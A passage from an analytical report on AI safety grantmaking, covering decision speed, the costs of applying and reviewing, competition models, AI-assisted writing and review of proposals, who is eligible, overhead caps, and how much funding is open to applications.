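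Decision speed seems to depend more on how many people must approve a grant than on how many read the application. Fast Grants had at least three reviewers for each grant, but enthusiasm from one or two was enough to approve it. On Lightspeed's venture track, a single Speculator could approve a grant. The Long-Term Future Fund usually needed only a manager and the chair to agree, but its median response time was still 29 days because both did this work around other jobs. The Fast Grants reviewers were also part-time, but they set aside enough hours to grade thousands of applications within days. BlueDot hasn't said how many people must approve a grant. In November it listed 18 staff, none with "grants" in their job title.

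Funders can also decide faster when they know the applicants or can check them easily. BlueDot has often seen its course participants' work before they apply, and it tells applicants that members of its community are more likely to get a Rapid Grant. Fast Grants knew few of its applicants personally, but a scientist who already runs a lab has a public record that a reviewer can check in minutes. The grantmaking.ai round was open to strangers, including people changing careers, and still finished in about a month. Familiarity may therefore explain why some schemes take five days and others a few weeks, but no funder has published separate decision times for known and unknown applicants.

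All of these schemes had at least some money before they opened. Makiievskyi had committed the full $1 million for grantmaking.ai, and BlueDot had a three-year, $25.6 million grant from Coefficient for its general work. Reviewers could approve a project without then having to find a donor for it. Fast Grants started with only part of its eventual budget, but several donors gave seven-figure sums without speaking to the organisers and left the choice of projects to the scheme. Lightspeed's funders, however, could change or withdraw their contributions after seeing the evaluations, so Habryka couldn't know the final budget when the round opened.

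Short reports probably do the least to speed up decisions, because grantees write them after the decision. Coefficient asks for no formal report by default and still commonly investigates for one to three months. Light reporting leaves staff more time for new applications, which matters to a funder making several grants a day. For its career grants, however, BlueDot can decide in two weeks on less evidence because it keeps checking after it has paid. It asks for brief weekly updates, regular check-ins and a final report. Staff can use the check-ins to change or narrow a plan that isn't working, and a grantee who finds a full-time job returns any unspent money.

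## How much work goes into each dollar awarded?

Most people who apply for an AI safety grant don't get one, so most of the hours that go into applications earn nothing. To see how much this costs, we can add up the hours, put a price on them and compare the total with the money awarded:

**applicants' cost per dollar = applications × hours per application × value of an hour ÷ money awarded**

The grantmaking.ai round gave $1 million to 33 of its 581 applicants. Nobody seems to have recorded how long they spent applying, but if each spent three hours and an hour is worth $50, the applications took $87,150 worth of time (581 × 3 × $50), or about 9 cents for every dollar awarded. Of that, $82,200 was the time of the 548 applicants who received no grant.

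The estimate depends heavily on both assumptions. If each application took ten hours, the cost would be 29 cents per dollar awarded. A commenter on *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* mentioned that the form had a field for pasting in an earlier application, so some applicants probably needed less than three hours.

The amount of money on offer matters just as much. Lightspeed Grants had about 600 applicants and a form that Oliver Habryka expected to take one or two hours. At $50 an hour, the applicants' time would be worth $30,000 to $60,000 in total, or 0.3 to 0.6 cents for each dollar of the $9.62 million they were competing for.

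Very small grants take little work per dollar awarded only if both the form and the preparation are short. At $50 an hour, the time spent on BlueDot's 15-minute form is worth $12.50. Assuming one applicant in five succeeds, applicants' time would cost about 2 cents per dollar awarded on an average Rapid Grant of $3,200. If each applicant also spent two hours working out a plan and a budget, the cost would be 18 cents.

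### What a second stage saves

For the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 expressions of interest (EOIs) and invited 101 full proposals. We assume that an EOI takes 10 hours and a full proposal takes 60.

| Process | Hours on EOIs | Hours on full proposals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 800 × 10 = 8,000 | 101 × 60 = 6,060 | 14,060 |
| Full proposals from everyone | 0 | 800 × 60 = 48,000 | 48,000 |

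The two-stage process saves about 70% of the hours. At £50 an hour and £27 million awarded, it cuts the applicants' cost from about 9 pence per pound to under 3. There is a quick way to work out the saving for any call:

**share of hours saved = 1 − (EOI hours ÷ full-proposal hours) − share of applicants invited**

Ten hours may be too low an estimate for the Alignment Project's EOI, which could run to 1,200 words. The Australian Centre for Health Services Innovation (AusHSI) set the same limit for its entire application, according to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*. Its applicants estimated spending about seven days on average, though half needed no more than four or five. If the EOI took seven days and the full proposal still took 60 hours, using two stages would save applicants no time. If the full proposal took five times as long as the EOI, the saving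 would return to 67%. Open Philanthropy's 300-word EOI was therefore a safer way to save applicants' time.

Experience elsewhere also suggests caution about expecting a short first stage to save much work. *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that writing proposals made up more than 80% of the total cost of running the two-stage competition for New Zealand's Marsden Fund, and that three-quarters of the writing went into the first stage. Even a short outline requires a research question, a team and a rough budget, which take time to settle.

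### How long academics spend

Nobody appears to have measured application hours across AI safety funders, but there are several surveys of academic scientists. Herbert and colleagues (2013) surveyed 285 Australian researchers who had applied to the country's main medical research funder, the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), in March 2012. These researchers had submitted 632 proposals, of which 21% succeeded, according to Lab Online's *Grant writing, a waste of time?* (2013). *Can't We Do Better?* reports that new proposals took 38 working days and resubmitted ones 28. The average was 34, or about 160 for each grant won, and Pollitt and colleagues put the cost at 14% of the money awarded.

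American academics reported fewer hours. Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015), in *To Apply or Not to Apply*, surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists about their latest application to a federal agency. Lead researchers had spent an average of 116 hours and the rest of the team 55. The average request was about $596,000. At $50 an hour and a 20% success rate, which was typical of the agencies at the time, the time spent applying cost about 7 cents per dollar awarded. The true figure is probably higher, because professors' time is probably worth more than $50 an hour.

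Pollitt and colleagues ran the newest and most complete survey, contacting applicants, reviewers and panel members from four schemes at two British research councils. They priced everyone's time at the average salary for the person's rank and region. An application cost £24,445, or 3% of the average £849,030 request. Only 23% of applications succeeded, so the cost per funded application was 13% of the grant. Applicants bore 89% of the cost, reviewers 7% and panel members 4%. The calculation leaves out the time of the councils' own staff.

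The median applicant in that survey spent 15 days preparing the application, and the median lead researcher spent 25. But only 11% of the people contacted replied, and those with the most to complain about may have been more likely to reply.

These costs are close to the 9 cents per dollar in the grantmaking.ai example, even though the academics worked for weeks and the AI safety applicants for an assumed three hours. The costs are similar because the academics asked for far more money and were about four times as likely to get it.

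Cutting paperwork would save only part of the time academics spend on applications. In the British survey, 58% of that time went on the case for support, background reading and research design. Budgets took 9%, and data management plans and similar documents took another 9%. Applicants' own universities required some of the paperwork. Independent researchers avoid university paperwork but have to do their own budgeting.

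Some of the time spent applying is useful to applicants. About 80% of the British applicants reported some or substantial benefit to their thinking, and 85% said applying had helped them find collaborators. They chose from a list of possible benefits, which may have led them to overstate those benefits. The American psychologists and astronomers also tended to agree that writing a proposal had sharpened their ideas.

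### A shorter form may not save time

The NHMRC later halved the length of its application. In *The impact of a streamlined funding application process on application time*, Barnett, Graves and colleagues (2015) surveyed applicants before and after the change. They estimated that researchers spent 614 working years on the shorter applications, 67 more than before. Researchers may decide how much time a grant is worth and use all of it, however long the form is. Competition may also have increased between the surveys. The study had no comparison group, so Barnett and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

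In 2012, two biology divisions of the US National Science Foundation switched from single-stage competitions twice a year to a two-stage competition once a year, partly to reduce applicants' work. Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, report that the total workload hardly fell and that the divisions later abandoned the second stage.

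AusHSI's short form is the best evidence on the other side. Applicants spent seven days on it, about a fifth of the NHMRC average, and had a decision within six to eight weeks. But AusHSI also gave much less money. Based on the figures in *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, it made 21 grants over four rounds, averaging about A$57,000, from 228 eligible applications. That is about 78 days of applicants' work for each grant. At 7.5 hours a day and an assumed A$50 an hour, the work was worth about half of the money awarded.

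AusHSI's form was short by academic standards but far too long for the size of the grants. Applicants may have stopped after seven days because the grant wasn't worth more work, which would fit Barnett and colleagues' first explanation.

### Why competition raises the cost

Gross and Bergstrom, a statistician and a biologist, worked out what happens if applicants behave this way. In their model, each researcher has a project of some value and decides how strong a proposal to write. The funder can't observe the value directly, so it funds the strongest proposals. Writing a stronger proposal takes more time away from research, but less so for someone with a better idea. A researcher whose project is worth v chooses the proposal strength x that makes this as large as possible:

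**(v₀ + v) × η(x) − (1 − k) × c(v, x)**

Here η(x) is the chance that a proposal of strength x wins, and c(v, x) is the value of the research given up to write it. The researcher recovers a share k of that value because writing the proposal clarifies their ideas. v₀ is any private reward for winning, such as a promotion.

Here is an invented example with ten researchers, whose projects are worth 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1. To keep things simple, v₀ and k are zero, the judges make no mistakes, and a proposal of strength x costs its writer x ÷ v. Suppose there are five grants. The researcher with the sixth-best project, worth 5, would be willing to spend up to 5 to win, which would produce a proposal of strength 25. The top five have to match that strength to keep their places, at a cost of between 2.5 and 4.2 each. With other numbers of grants, the results are:

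| Grants | Value of funded projects | Spent on proposals | Share spent | Left per grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 54 | 1.9 | 4% | 5.8 |
| 5 | 40 | 16.1 | 40% | 4.8 |
| 3 | 27 | 16.5 | 61% | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 8.1 | 81% | 1.9 |

With nine grants, the winners only have to beat someone with a poor project, who wouldn't work hard for a grant, but with one grant, the best researcher has to beat someone whose project is nearly as good. Gross and Bergstrom prove that if judges are accurate and very many people compete, the value lost to preparing applications approaches the full value of the funded research as the number of awards falls to one.

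Reviewers' mistakes reduce the effort spent on applications a little, because applicants have less reason to keep polishing a very good proposal if reviewers can't tell it from an excellent one. But private rewards for winning make people work harder for the same grants. If those rewards are large and grants are few, applying can use up more research than the grants fund. This could apply to people trying to enter AI safety, since a first grant probably has some value as a credential.

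One remedy is a partial lottery. Suppose the five best proposals in our example qualify for a draw for a single grant. Qualifying is worth a fifth as much as winning, so researchers put in a fifth of the effort they would if all five qualifiers were guaranteed grants. The winning project is worth 8 on average, and writing the proposals uses up research worth 3.2 in total. That leaves 4.8, compared with 1.9 in a straight contest for the same grant. The funder gets a worse project on average, but much less research is lost to writing. The Volkswagen Foundation and two funding programmes in New Zealand had begun using partial lotteries by 2019.

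Gross and Bergstrom did not base their numerical examples on data, and their results apply best to long-running competitions in which applicants have learned what it takes to win. AI safety has few such competitions. The grantmaking.ai applicants, for example, couldn't have known their odds. Each application brought in $1,721 on average, which would justify up to 34 hours of work at $50 an hour. If the round became a regular event and more people learned what its reviewers liked, applicants could spend far more than the three hours we assumed before applying stopped being worthwhile.

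This kind of competition is weaker at a funder that has plenty of money and supports everything above a fixed standard, as Coefficient Giving intended to do in its AI governance call. Applicants who meet that standard gain nothing from outdoing each other. They compete again if the funder raises the standard whenever money runs short, as the Long-Term Future Fund did.

### The case for making people work

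The same model also contains the best argument for making applications demanding. It is easier to write a strong proposal for a good idea than for a poor one, so a demanding form helps a funder find the good ideas. If applying took no effort, many more people would apply, and reviewers would have to do all the sorting.

In the American survey, the hours that academics spent applying had no relation to whether they won. This isn't evidence against the argument, because people with good ideas should need fewer hours to reach the same standard. The British survey fits that expectation slightly better. Successful applicants spent a median of 19.5 days, against 16 for rejected ones, but after Pollitt and colleagues adjusted for experience and other differences, success was associated with fewer days. However, successful applicants may have been better writers.

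Short forms attract weak applications. An earlier scheme, Effective Altruism Grants, used a short form because its organisers thought a long one would be too burdensome for small, speculative grants. They rejected 413 of 722 applications in the first round, according to *Effective Altruism Grants project update*. The grantmaking.ai team screened out 143 of 581.

Using a longer form to discourage weak applicants can take far more of applicants' time than it saves reviewers. Suppose the grantmaking.ai team had added five hours of work to its application, and this had kept away all 143 of the applicants it screened out. If rejecting each one took ten minutes, the team would have saved 24 hours. The remaining 438 applicants would have spent another 2,190 hours, or about 90 for each hour saved. Reviewers' time may be scarcer than applicants' time, but it is hardly 90 times as valuable. Effective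 Altruism Grants more sensibly asked for more information only when the short form left reviewers unsure.

### When AI writes the application

Language models further weaken the case for demanding forms. A long proposal is a useful test only if people with poor ideas find it harder to write, and AI can now produce a fluent one for almost anybody. Applicants may not save much time. In the example with ten researchers, if AI halved the work needed to write a proposal of any given strength, the winners would need proposals twice as strong and would do the same amount of work as before.

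At some point, more polish must stop making a difference. Reviewers then have to rely on things that are harder to generate, such as finished work, references and conversations. BlueDot already uses all three for some of its career grants.

Times Higher Education's *AI helped researchers win NIH grants. Will science suffer?* (2026) reports on an analysis of thousands of applications to two large American science funders, including confidential rejected ones. If the headline is right that AI helped applicants win, reviewers were rewarding something AI can supply. That could be better writing, but it could also be better planning, which funders should reward.

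Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* that applications to UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, have nearly doubled since 2017, while the success rate has fallen from 36% to 19%. Those figures imply roughly the same number of awards as before, so if each application still takes as long to write, applicants now do nearly twice as much work per award. AI can't be the whole explanation, because the increase is measured from several years before chatbots could write a usable proposal.

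Private funders are under similar pressure. The blogger Scott Alexander runs a grants programme that covers AI safety among many other subjects. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) reports that he funded 42 of 654 applications and turned down some good ideas because nobody could examine them closely enough. About 100 people who had offered to help with reviewing were not called on, because no application clearly matched their expertise.

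Some funders, including Lightcone Commons and Coefficient, now try to detect AI-written text. A detector can't distinguish an AI-generated plan from an applicant's own plan that AI tidied up, so a strict filter could reject a good researcher who writes poorly in English and used AI to help.

### When AI reads it

Funders can use AI too. Stanford Impact Labs, a university programme that funds social research, gets more than 70 letters of interest a year and shortlists about 15. Its staff built a system in which AI agents researched each proposal, then ranked the proposals using more than a thousand pairwise comparisons. According to the programme's *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*, this took two days and cost about $200 (around $3 per letter), compared with $3,000 (around $43 per letter) for the usual first review.

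The staff also tested the system on more than 200 applications from the previous four years. It was about as good as the generalist human reviewers at identifying the proposals the programme eventually funded, though it shortlisted somewhat different projects. This comparison is a reasonable test of whether AI can copy the existing process, but it can't show whether that process chose the right projects.

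Thorne and colleagues got much worse results. They took six real proposals to a British research council and damaged them in 42 ways, such as inflating the budget, removing key staff or deleting explanations. AI reviewers detected only 21% of the flaws. The best method, reading a proposal section by section, detected 29%. A system in which five AI personalities reviewed each other's work did no better than a single reading. The systems missed nearly all the changes that made a proposal less clear, perhaps because language models are so good at inferring what a writer meant.

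Thorne and colleagues used a small open model that could run on one graphics card, because the proposals were confidential. Their results are therefore weak evidence about what the strongest models can do. But they do show that a funder should test its own system with planted mistakes before relying on it, which would take little effort.

Lightcone Commons gives its recommenders AI tools and a generous budget for them, and lets each person decide how to use them. That seems reasonable while nobody knows which methods work best, but it makes it hard to tell what difference the tools made.

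### What a grant costs the funder

Lightspeed is one of the few AI safety funding schemes whose running costs we know something about. Habryka said it paid five evaluators $20,000 each and used about eight months of staff time to distribute around $10 million. The evaluators' fees were about 1% of the money distributed. If we assume a month of staff time cost $15,000, the whole round cost about $220,000, or roughly $2,300 for each of the 95 funded projects.

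That figure is probably too low, since much of the work was Habryka's own. He valued his time at about $700,000 a year, including the value of other work he could have done for his organisation. If all eight months were valued at that rate, the cost would be nearly $6,000 per project, or 6% of the money awarded. He thought running more rounds would be unsustainable without about $500,000 a year to pay for it.

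Lightcone Commons instead charges donors a fee on top of each grant. Recommenders get 2% of the money they direct and the platform gets 3%, with discounts for large donors. Habryka forecast a first round of roughly $20 million, on which the full 5% would be $1 million. In *Lightcone Commons*, he tells new recommenders to expect at least 40 to 50 hours to get started and another 20 to 30 each round. Recommenders spend much of the initial time learning about the applicants and explaining their own priorities, so later rounds should take less time.

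The platform also saves donors work. Habryka suggests that someone who doesn't know any of the recommenders spend about 10 hours deciding whom to trust, compared with around 50 to choose projects directly.

The percentage fee pays recommenders less for the same amount of work when grants are small. A recommender earns $100 for directing $5,000 to a project and $10,000 for directing $500,000. The larger grant may deserve more thought, but hardly a hundred times as much. Finding ten good small projects takes more work than finding one large project, but earns the same fee if the total is the same.

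### Why large funders avoid small grants

Much of the work on a grant doesn't depend on its size. Staff have to check the recipient's identity, write a contract and arrange the payment whether the grant is $5,000 or $500,000. They also have to read all the applications they reject. If these costs come to $3,000 per grant, an assumed figure within the range of the Lightspeed estimates, they weigh very differently on different sizes:

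| Grant | Fixed cost | Cost as a share of the grant |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $3,000 | 60% |
| $50,000 | $3,000 | 6% |
| $500,000 | $3,000 | 0.6% |

A funder would have to make grants of at least $60,000 to keep the cost at or below 5% of the grant. Under the same limit, BlueDot could spend no more than $160 on its average Rapid Grant, including the time spent reading unsuccessful applications. That isn't enough to pay for an interview and references.

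For a funder with more money than staff, the time spent reviewing an application matters more than the expense. Coefficient's three technical AI safety grantmakers expected to give away more than $130 million in 2025. If each worked 1,800 hours, they awarded about $24,000 per working hour. In the ten hours it might take to review a $30,000 request, they would award about $240,000 on average. A small grant might be unusually valuable, but this difference explains why a busy grantmaker would rather leave small requests to someone else.

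### Many small grants or a few large ones?

Fixed costs favour large grants, but the first dollars a project receives usually do more good than later ones, which favours small grants. Gross and Bergstrom's model doesn't settle which matters more. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a grant of size g produces value in proportion to gᵃ, where a is less than 1, so that each extra dollar does a little less good. If every grant also has a fixed cost F and there are plenty of equally good projects, a budget does the most good with grants of this size:

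**best grant size = F × a ÷ (1 − a)**

For F, we can take the funder's assumed $3,000 and add the $2,600 or so of applicants' time behind each award in the grantmaking.ai example. That gives $5,600:

| Extra value from doubling a grant | a | Best grant size |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | 0.5 | $5,600 |
| 74% | 0.8 | $22,400 |
| 93% | 0.95 | $106,400 |

The best size is nearly twenty times larger in the last row than in the first, and we don't know which row best fits AI safety research. It probably varies by project. Computing time for one experiment may produce most of its value in the first few thousand dollars, while a new organisation may need several staff before it can do anything useful.

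Some projects also need a minimum amount to happen at all. A commenter on the *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* post was doing AI safety work as a volunteer alongside a full-time job, and wanted enough money to quit the job. A grant of $5,000 would have made little difference. One of the organisers suggested that the commenter set a minimum acceptable grant, such as $30,000 for six months.

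A larger grant doesn't necessarily take more work to apply for. In the British survey, applicants spent a median of 15 days on proposals for both the smallest and the largest quarter of grants, and 20 days on those in between. A funder that splits its budget into smaller awards therefore can't count on applicants to write shorter proposals. It has to keep the form short and make clear that extra work won't help.

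Longer grants save work too, because grantees don't have to apply again so soon. At grantmaking.ai's success rate and three hours per application, applicants together spend about 53 hours for every grant awarded. That work covers one year of funding if the grant lasts a year, but a two-year grant reduces it to about 26 hours per funded year. However, the funder has to commit the second year's money before seeing what the first year produced.

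## Who can apply, and whom does each design favour?

Funders can also save work by limiting who may apply. AI Forge, the joint programme of DARPA and the US National Science Foundation, has some of the narrowest eligibility rules in the field. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, says in its question-and-answer page *About AI Forge* that only US universities and military academies may apply, and each may send one abstract per cycle. The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident, though someone on an H-1B work visa can be the technical lead.

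A professor can email the abstract directly but must include an endorsement letter signed by the university's administration. If two abstracts arrive from the same university, AI Forge evaluates only the first one that meets the rules. At a university with ten suitable research groups, competition for that letter may therefore be the toughest part of applying. The other nine groups can join another university's bid, which doesn't count against the limit, or wait about six months for the next cycle.

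The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project to academic institutions, nonprofits and companies in any country. It counts an institution as academic if it could receive money from its own country's research funding agency. Companies faced extra terms and might get an equity investment instead of a grant.

Individuals had a harder time qualifying to lead a project. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation for the whole length of the grant. Most British PhD students live on stipends, so they could join a team but not lead it. PhD students in the Netherlands could have led a team if their university employed them, as is usual there. A postdoc with nine months left on a contract would have needed an extension to lead a year-long project.

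The institute gave slightly inconsistent answers about independent researchers. It said in one answer that it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant, and in another that it might do so, case by case. A strict reading of the employment rule would have excluded them. Independents were welcome to apply, but they had to write the application without knowing who would host them.

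Mercor's fund also pays only institutions, but its definition is broader. Manifund lists the eligible applicants as universities, nonprofit research organisations, public benefit corporations (companies with a stated social purpose) and small startups that don't sell AI training data, which is Mercor's own business.

### Places the money can't reach

Other funders accept almost anyone but can't pay people everywhere. BlueDot lists 23 countries and territories where it can't send money. Some, such as North Korea and Iran, are under heavy sanctions, but the list also includes India and China, which together have more than a third of the world's people. Oliver Habryka wrote in *Lightcone Commons* that in his experience it was "approximately impossible" to send money to Russia or India.

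India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act restricts donations from abroad, but a reader in India pointed out to Habryka that it doesn't cover payments for services in the ordinary course of someone's business. Lightcone Commons has a company that signs contracts for non-charitable grants, so perhaps it could hire an Indian researcher instead of giving them a grant. Habryka said most of his experience was with grants, agreed that paying for services might be a lot easier, and promised to look into it. Even if this works, it will mostly help people who already sell research services abroad, since a student would have trouble showing that the work was part of their ordinary business.

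The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025), a call for research on cooperation problems involving AI, was open to people anywhere, but the foundation warned of longer processing times for applicants without an affiliation and for those in countries that score badly on an index of perceived corruption.

### What a university grants office does

A professor usually can't accept a research grant personally. The contract is between the funder and the university. Staff in a central office, often called the grants office or research office, check the budget, add the university's overhead, negotiate the terms and collect the signatures. After the award, they handle invoices and financial reports.

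AI Forge relied on these offices before it had any funding to offer. In June 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) asked universities to describe their research strengths in up to eight pages. DARPA asked for one reply per university, authorised by a vice president for research or someone of similar rank, and would not read submissions from individual professors. The University of Colorado Boulder's *NSF-DARPA Request for Information*, a notice from one such office, asked for details of expertise, facilities and past work from across the campus. DARPA's *AI Forge* reports nearly 130 replies.

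A good grants office makes long applications easier to manage. AI Forge limits the main abstract to five pages, but the package also includes a cover sheet, a resource estimate, an intellectual property disclosure, a form about foreign participants, CVs and the signed letter. The office has handled most of these documents before, so the professor can concentrate on the science. An independent researcher facing a similar package would have to learn what each document was for.

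Universities can also cope better with payment in arrears. If an Alignment Project team spends an average award of about £450,000 evenly over a year, it has to cover about £37,500 each month before the money comes in. A university could do this easily, but a new nonprofit with three employees might not be able to pay their salaries.

The same office makes small, fast grants awkward. Its staff may have to read the terms and set up an account whether the grant is $3,000 or $300,000, and they have little reason to process the smaller one first. If BlueDot decides in five days and the university then takes six weeks to accept the money, the applicant gains little from the quick decision. Some academics can avoid this by accepting a small grant as individuals, if their employer allows it.

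Coefficient Giving's payment medians for 2024 are the best measurements of these delays. Universities waited about a month longer for their money than other nonprofits, both in the US and abroad. University grants may have been larger or more complicated, so the offices may not be responsible for the whole difference.

DARPA evidently expected trouble too, since it asked each university whether it had ever signed a subcontract containing the government's standard terms within 30 days of being selected. It asked universities that hadn't which terms slowed them down, giving intellectual property and limits on publication as examples. DARPA doesn't appear to have published the answers, which would be the most useful data on this subject.

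Some funders leave university offices little to negotiate. UK AISI, for example, said its funding agreement was typically not negotiable. This can save weeks if the university accepts the terms, but a university that objects to any term may have to turn down the grant.

### Ten percent for overhead

Universities charge grants for indirect costs such as buildings, libraries and the grants office. Many large American research universities have negotiated federal rates above 50% of direct costs. Private AI safety funders often pay much less. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, a call that closed on 31 October 2026, allowed indirect costs of up to 10% of direct research costs, and the Cooperative AI Foundation had the same limit.

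Here is the gap for a university with an assumed rate of 55%:

| Direct research costs | University's usual charge | Paid under a 10% cap | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | $16,500 | $3,000 | $13,500 |
| $100,000 | $55,000 | $10,000 | $45,000 |
| $600,000 | $330,000 | $60,000 | $270,000 |

The real gap is usually smaller, because universities leave some costs, such as tuition, out of the calculation. Many also accept lower rates from charities, especially if the charity applies the same limit to everyone. Foresight Institute lists 30 people and organisations it has previously funded, and at least 16 are at universities. If the cap applied to those grants, it didn't stop universities from accepting them. But a professor may need special permission to accept a low rate, which adds work for the grants office.

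A gift would avoid much of this, because universities usually take a smaller share of gifts than of grants and have fewer terms to negotiate. The Cooperative AI Foundation chose to pay universities through grants, so university offices had to handle a full agreement in return for 10% overhead.

Government funders are more generous with overhead. The Alignment Project covers indirect costs that support the funded research, and AI Forge lets universities include them within its $1.5 million limit. At a 55% overhead rate, only about $968,000 of a $1.5 million AI Forge award would pay for the research itself, compared with about $1.36 million at 10%. A private funder that caps overhead therefore gets more research per dollar, if the university agrees to cover the rest.

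### Why individuals are harder to pay

Paying a researcher directly is often harder for a charity than funding another charity. A charity has to spend its money on charitable purposes, and if it gives to another charity, the recipient is under the same obligation. A private individual isn't, so the funder has to do more to make sure that the work counts as charitable and that the money goes towards it.

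The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) specialised in such grants. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its departing lead wrote that most of the fund's grants had caused the Centre for Effective Altruism no difficulty. The exceptions included grants to individuals, to companies, and for work close to policy or advocacy. Because these took time and carried risk, the lead had gradually begun to consider only grants the centre could comfortably handle.

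Applicants would never have seen that last effect, because an individual whose unusual project the fund would once have pursued might have received a rejection, and nobody would have recorded the legal work as the reason. The lead thought the centre's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working within it. The Transformative AI Fund still accepts the same kinds of applicants, and EA Funds and the centre are trying to make their grants easier to process.

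Lightcone Commons uses two legal entities to deal with the problem. If an individual's work qualifies as charitable, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship, which means a registered organisation receives and administers the grant for them. If the work doesn't qualify, the platform's company can sign a contract instead. Some donors can give only to charitable work, so applicants whose work doesn't qualify have fewer possible backers.

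A funder that is set up to pay individuals can do so without long delays. Coefficient's median of 22 days from approval to payment covered both individuals and US nonprofits. That figure includes only approved applicants, so it doesn't measure how many individuals a cautious funder turns away.

### Being known to the funder

Who gets a grant depends on funders' preferences as well as their formal rules. BlueDot openly favours people from its courses and the wider field, and Foresight strongly prioritised people who would spend time at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. A researcher in Nairobi could apply to Foresight, but would have had to explain how they planned to be there in person.

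Regranting platforms favour applicants who know a regrantor, or who at least write things that regrantors read. Manifund's public proposals let people without such connections compete for attention, and they suit applicants who write well and are comfortable applying in public. They work less well for someone who hasn't yet told their employer that they want to leave.

Besides the Speculators who are also recommenders for Lightcone Commons, other judges have roles at more than one funder. Lowe Lundin of the Transformative AI Fund is also a Lightcone Commons recommender, Marcus Abramovitch of the Falcon Fund reviewed applications for grantmaking.ai, and JueYan Zhang of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' trustworthy AI programme. An applicant who impresses one of them has a head start at more than one funder, and a bad impression may also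 affect later applications elsewhere.

Critics think too much of the money goes to the grantmakers' friends. One former manager of the LTFF decided not to return after FTX's collapse, partly because they were sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. When the fund announced its closure, a commenter predicted that many recipients of its last grants would be friends and former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

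The usual reply is that personal knowledge makes quick decisions possible. Someone who has worked with an applicant for a year already knows most of what a stranger would have to find out through references and interviews. Personal knowledge may also protect funders from dishonest applicants. Habryka argues that applicants have reasons to oversell themselves, which makes judging them partly adversarial. One reader of his announcement had seen manipulative people apply for grants successfully.

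Both sides can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people known to a funder and 400 strangers apply, and 30% of each group have good projects. The reviewers fund only good projects, but they recognise 90% of the good ones from people they know and 40% of those from strangers:

| | Known to the funder | Strangers |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 100 | 400 |
| Good projects | 30 | 120 |
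| Funded | 27 | 48 |
| Success rate | 27% | 12% |
| Good projects missed | 3 | 72 |

The known applicants do more than twice as well without any favouritism, and every grant is a good one. But the funder misses 72 good projects from strangers, and it would miss even more if it responded by relying more on personal contacts. It would do better to spend its extra time on the strangers, for whom an interview or a work sample could change the decision.

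Outsiders couldn't tell this fund from one that favoured its friends. A funder could help show which it is by publishing separate success rates for applicants its reviewers knew and those they didn't, along with how the projects turned out, but no AI safety funder seems to do so. The Cooperative AI Foundation has a more modest safeguard. Its advisers and contractors may apply for grants, but outside reviewers then play an important part in judging their applications.

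Prizes for finished work are another way to reduce the advantage of being known, because judges can assess the result instead of a plan. The Corrigibility Research Fund paid $75,000 in such prizes between July and September 2026. But prizes favour people who can afford to do the work before anyone pays them.

### Money without an application form

Most of the field's money goes to groups that funders find themselves. In Manifund's November table, only six of the thirteen main funders take general applications: the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($64 million expected in 2026), Lightcone Commons ($45 million), BlueDot ($11 million), GTR ($10 million), Manifund itself ($8 million) and the Transformative AI Fund ($4 million). Together they account for $142 million of about $1.85 billion, or 7.7%.

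The other seven are harder to approach:

| Funder | Expected in 2026 | Ways in, as of 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $1 billion | Calls for field-building and events; Project Tailwind for founders |
| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $250 million | None for AI safety |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $200 million | Occasional calls, none open |
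| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $100 million | Email, but most proposals get no reply |
| Astralis | $100 million | No unsolicited requests, though people can email about funding; its 2026 call has closed |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $40 million | No form; a public proposal on Manifund may help |
| Schmidt Sciences | $20 million | Occasional calls, none open |

The 7.7% is only a rough guide because the table counts some money twice, such as most of the LTFF's last $2.8 million and a similar amount that the Tactical Opportunities Fund gave through Manifund. Removing both would lower the share to about 7.4%.

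Coefficient's open calls matter much more. Manifund doesn't count Coefficient among the funders that take general applications, although one of Coefficient's teams has a form for field-building work that fits none of its calls. Nobody outside Coefficient knows how much of the billion dollars will go to people who answered a call or filled in that form. If a tenth did, the open share of the total would rise to about 13%. A single award at the top of Project Tailwind's range, $200 million, would be more than the six open funders together expect to give this year.

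Most people who get an AI safety grant probably apply through an open form, even though most of the money goes elsewhere. By 1 November, BlueDot had made about 1,250 grants in 2026, Manifund had moved money to about 167 projects, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had recommended 115 grants. Coefficient's public database, which is incomplete, listed 88 grants in its two relevant funds for the year, averaging about $3.3 million.

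A funder that gives a few very large grants can sensibly look for its own grantees. Astralis gave more than $30 million to just over 15 groups in its first 18 months, and had little need for an open application form to find them. This approach works less well for a promising team that nobody at the funder has heard of. Grantmakers may also look mostly for people like themselves. One critic estimated that the field's grantmaking teams had four academic-style thinkers for every political advocate, and suggested that this was partly why they funded so much research and so little advocacy.

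### Four applicants

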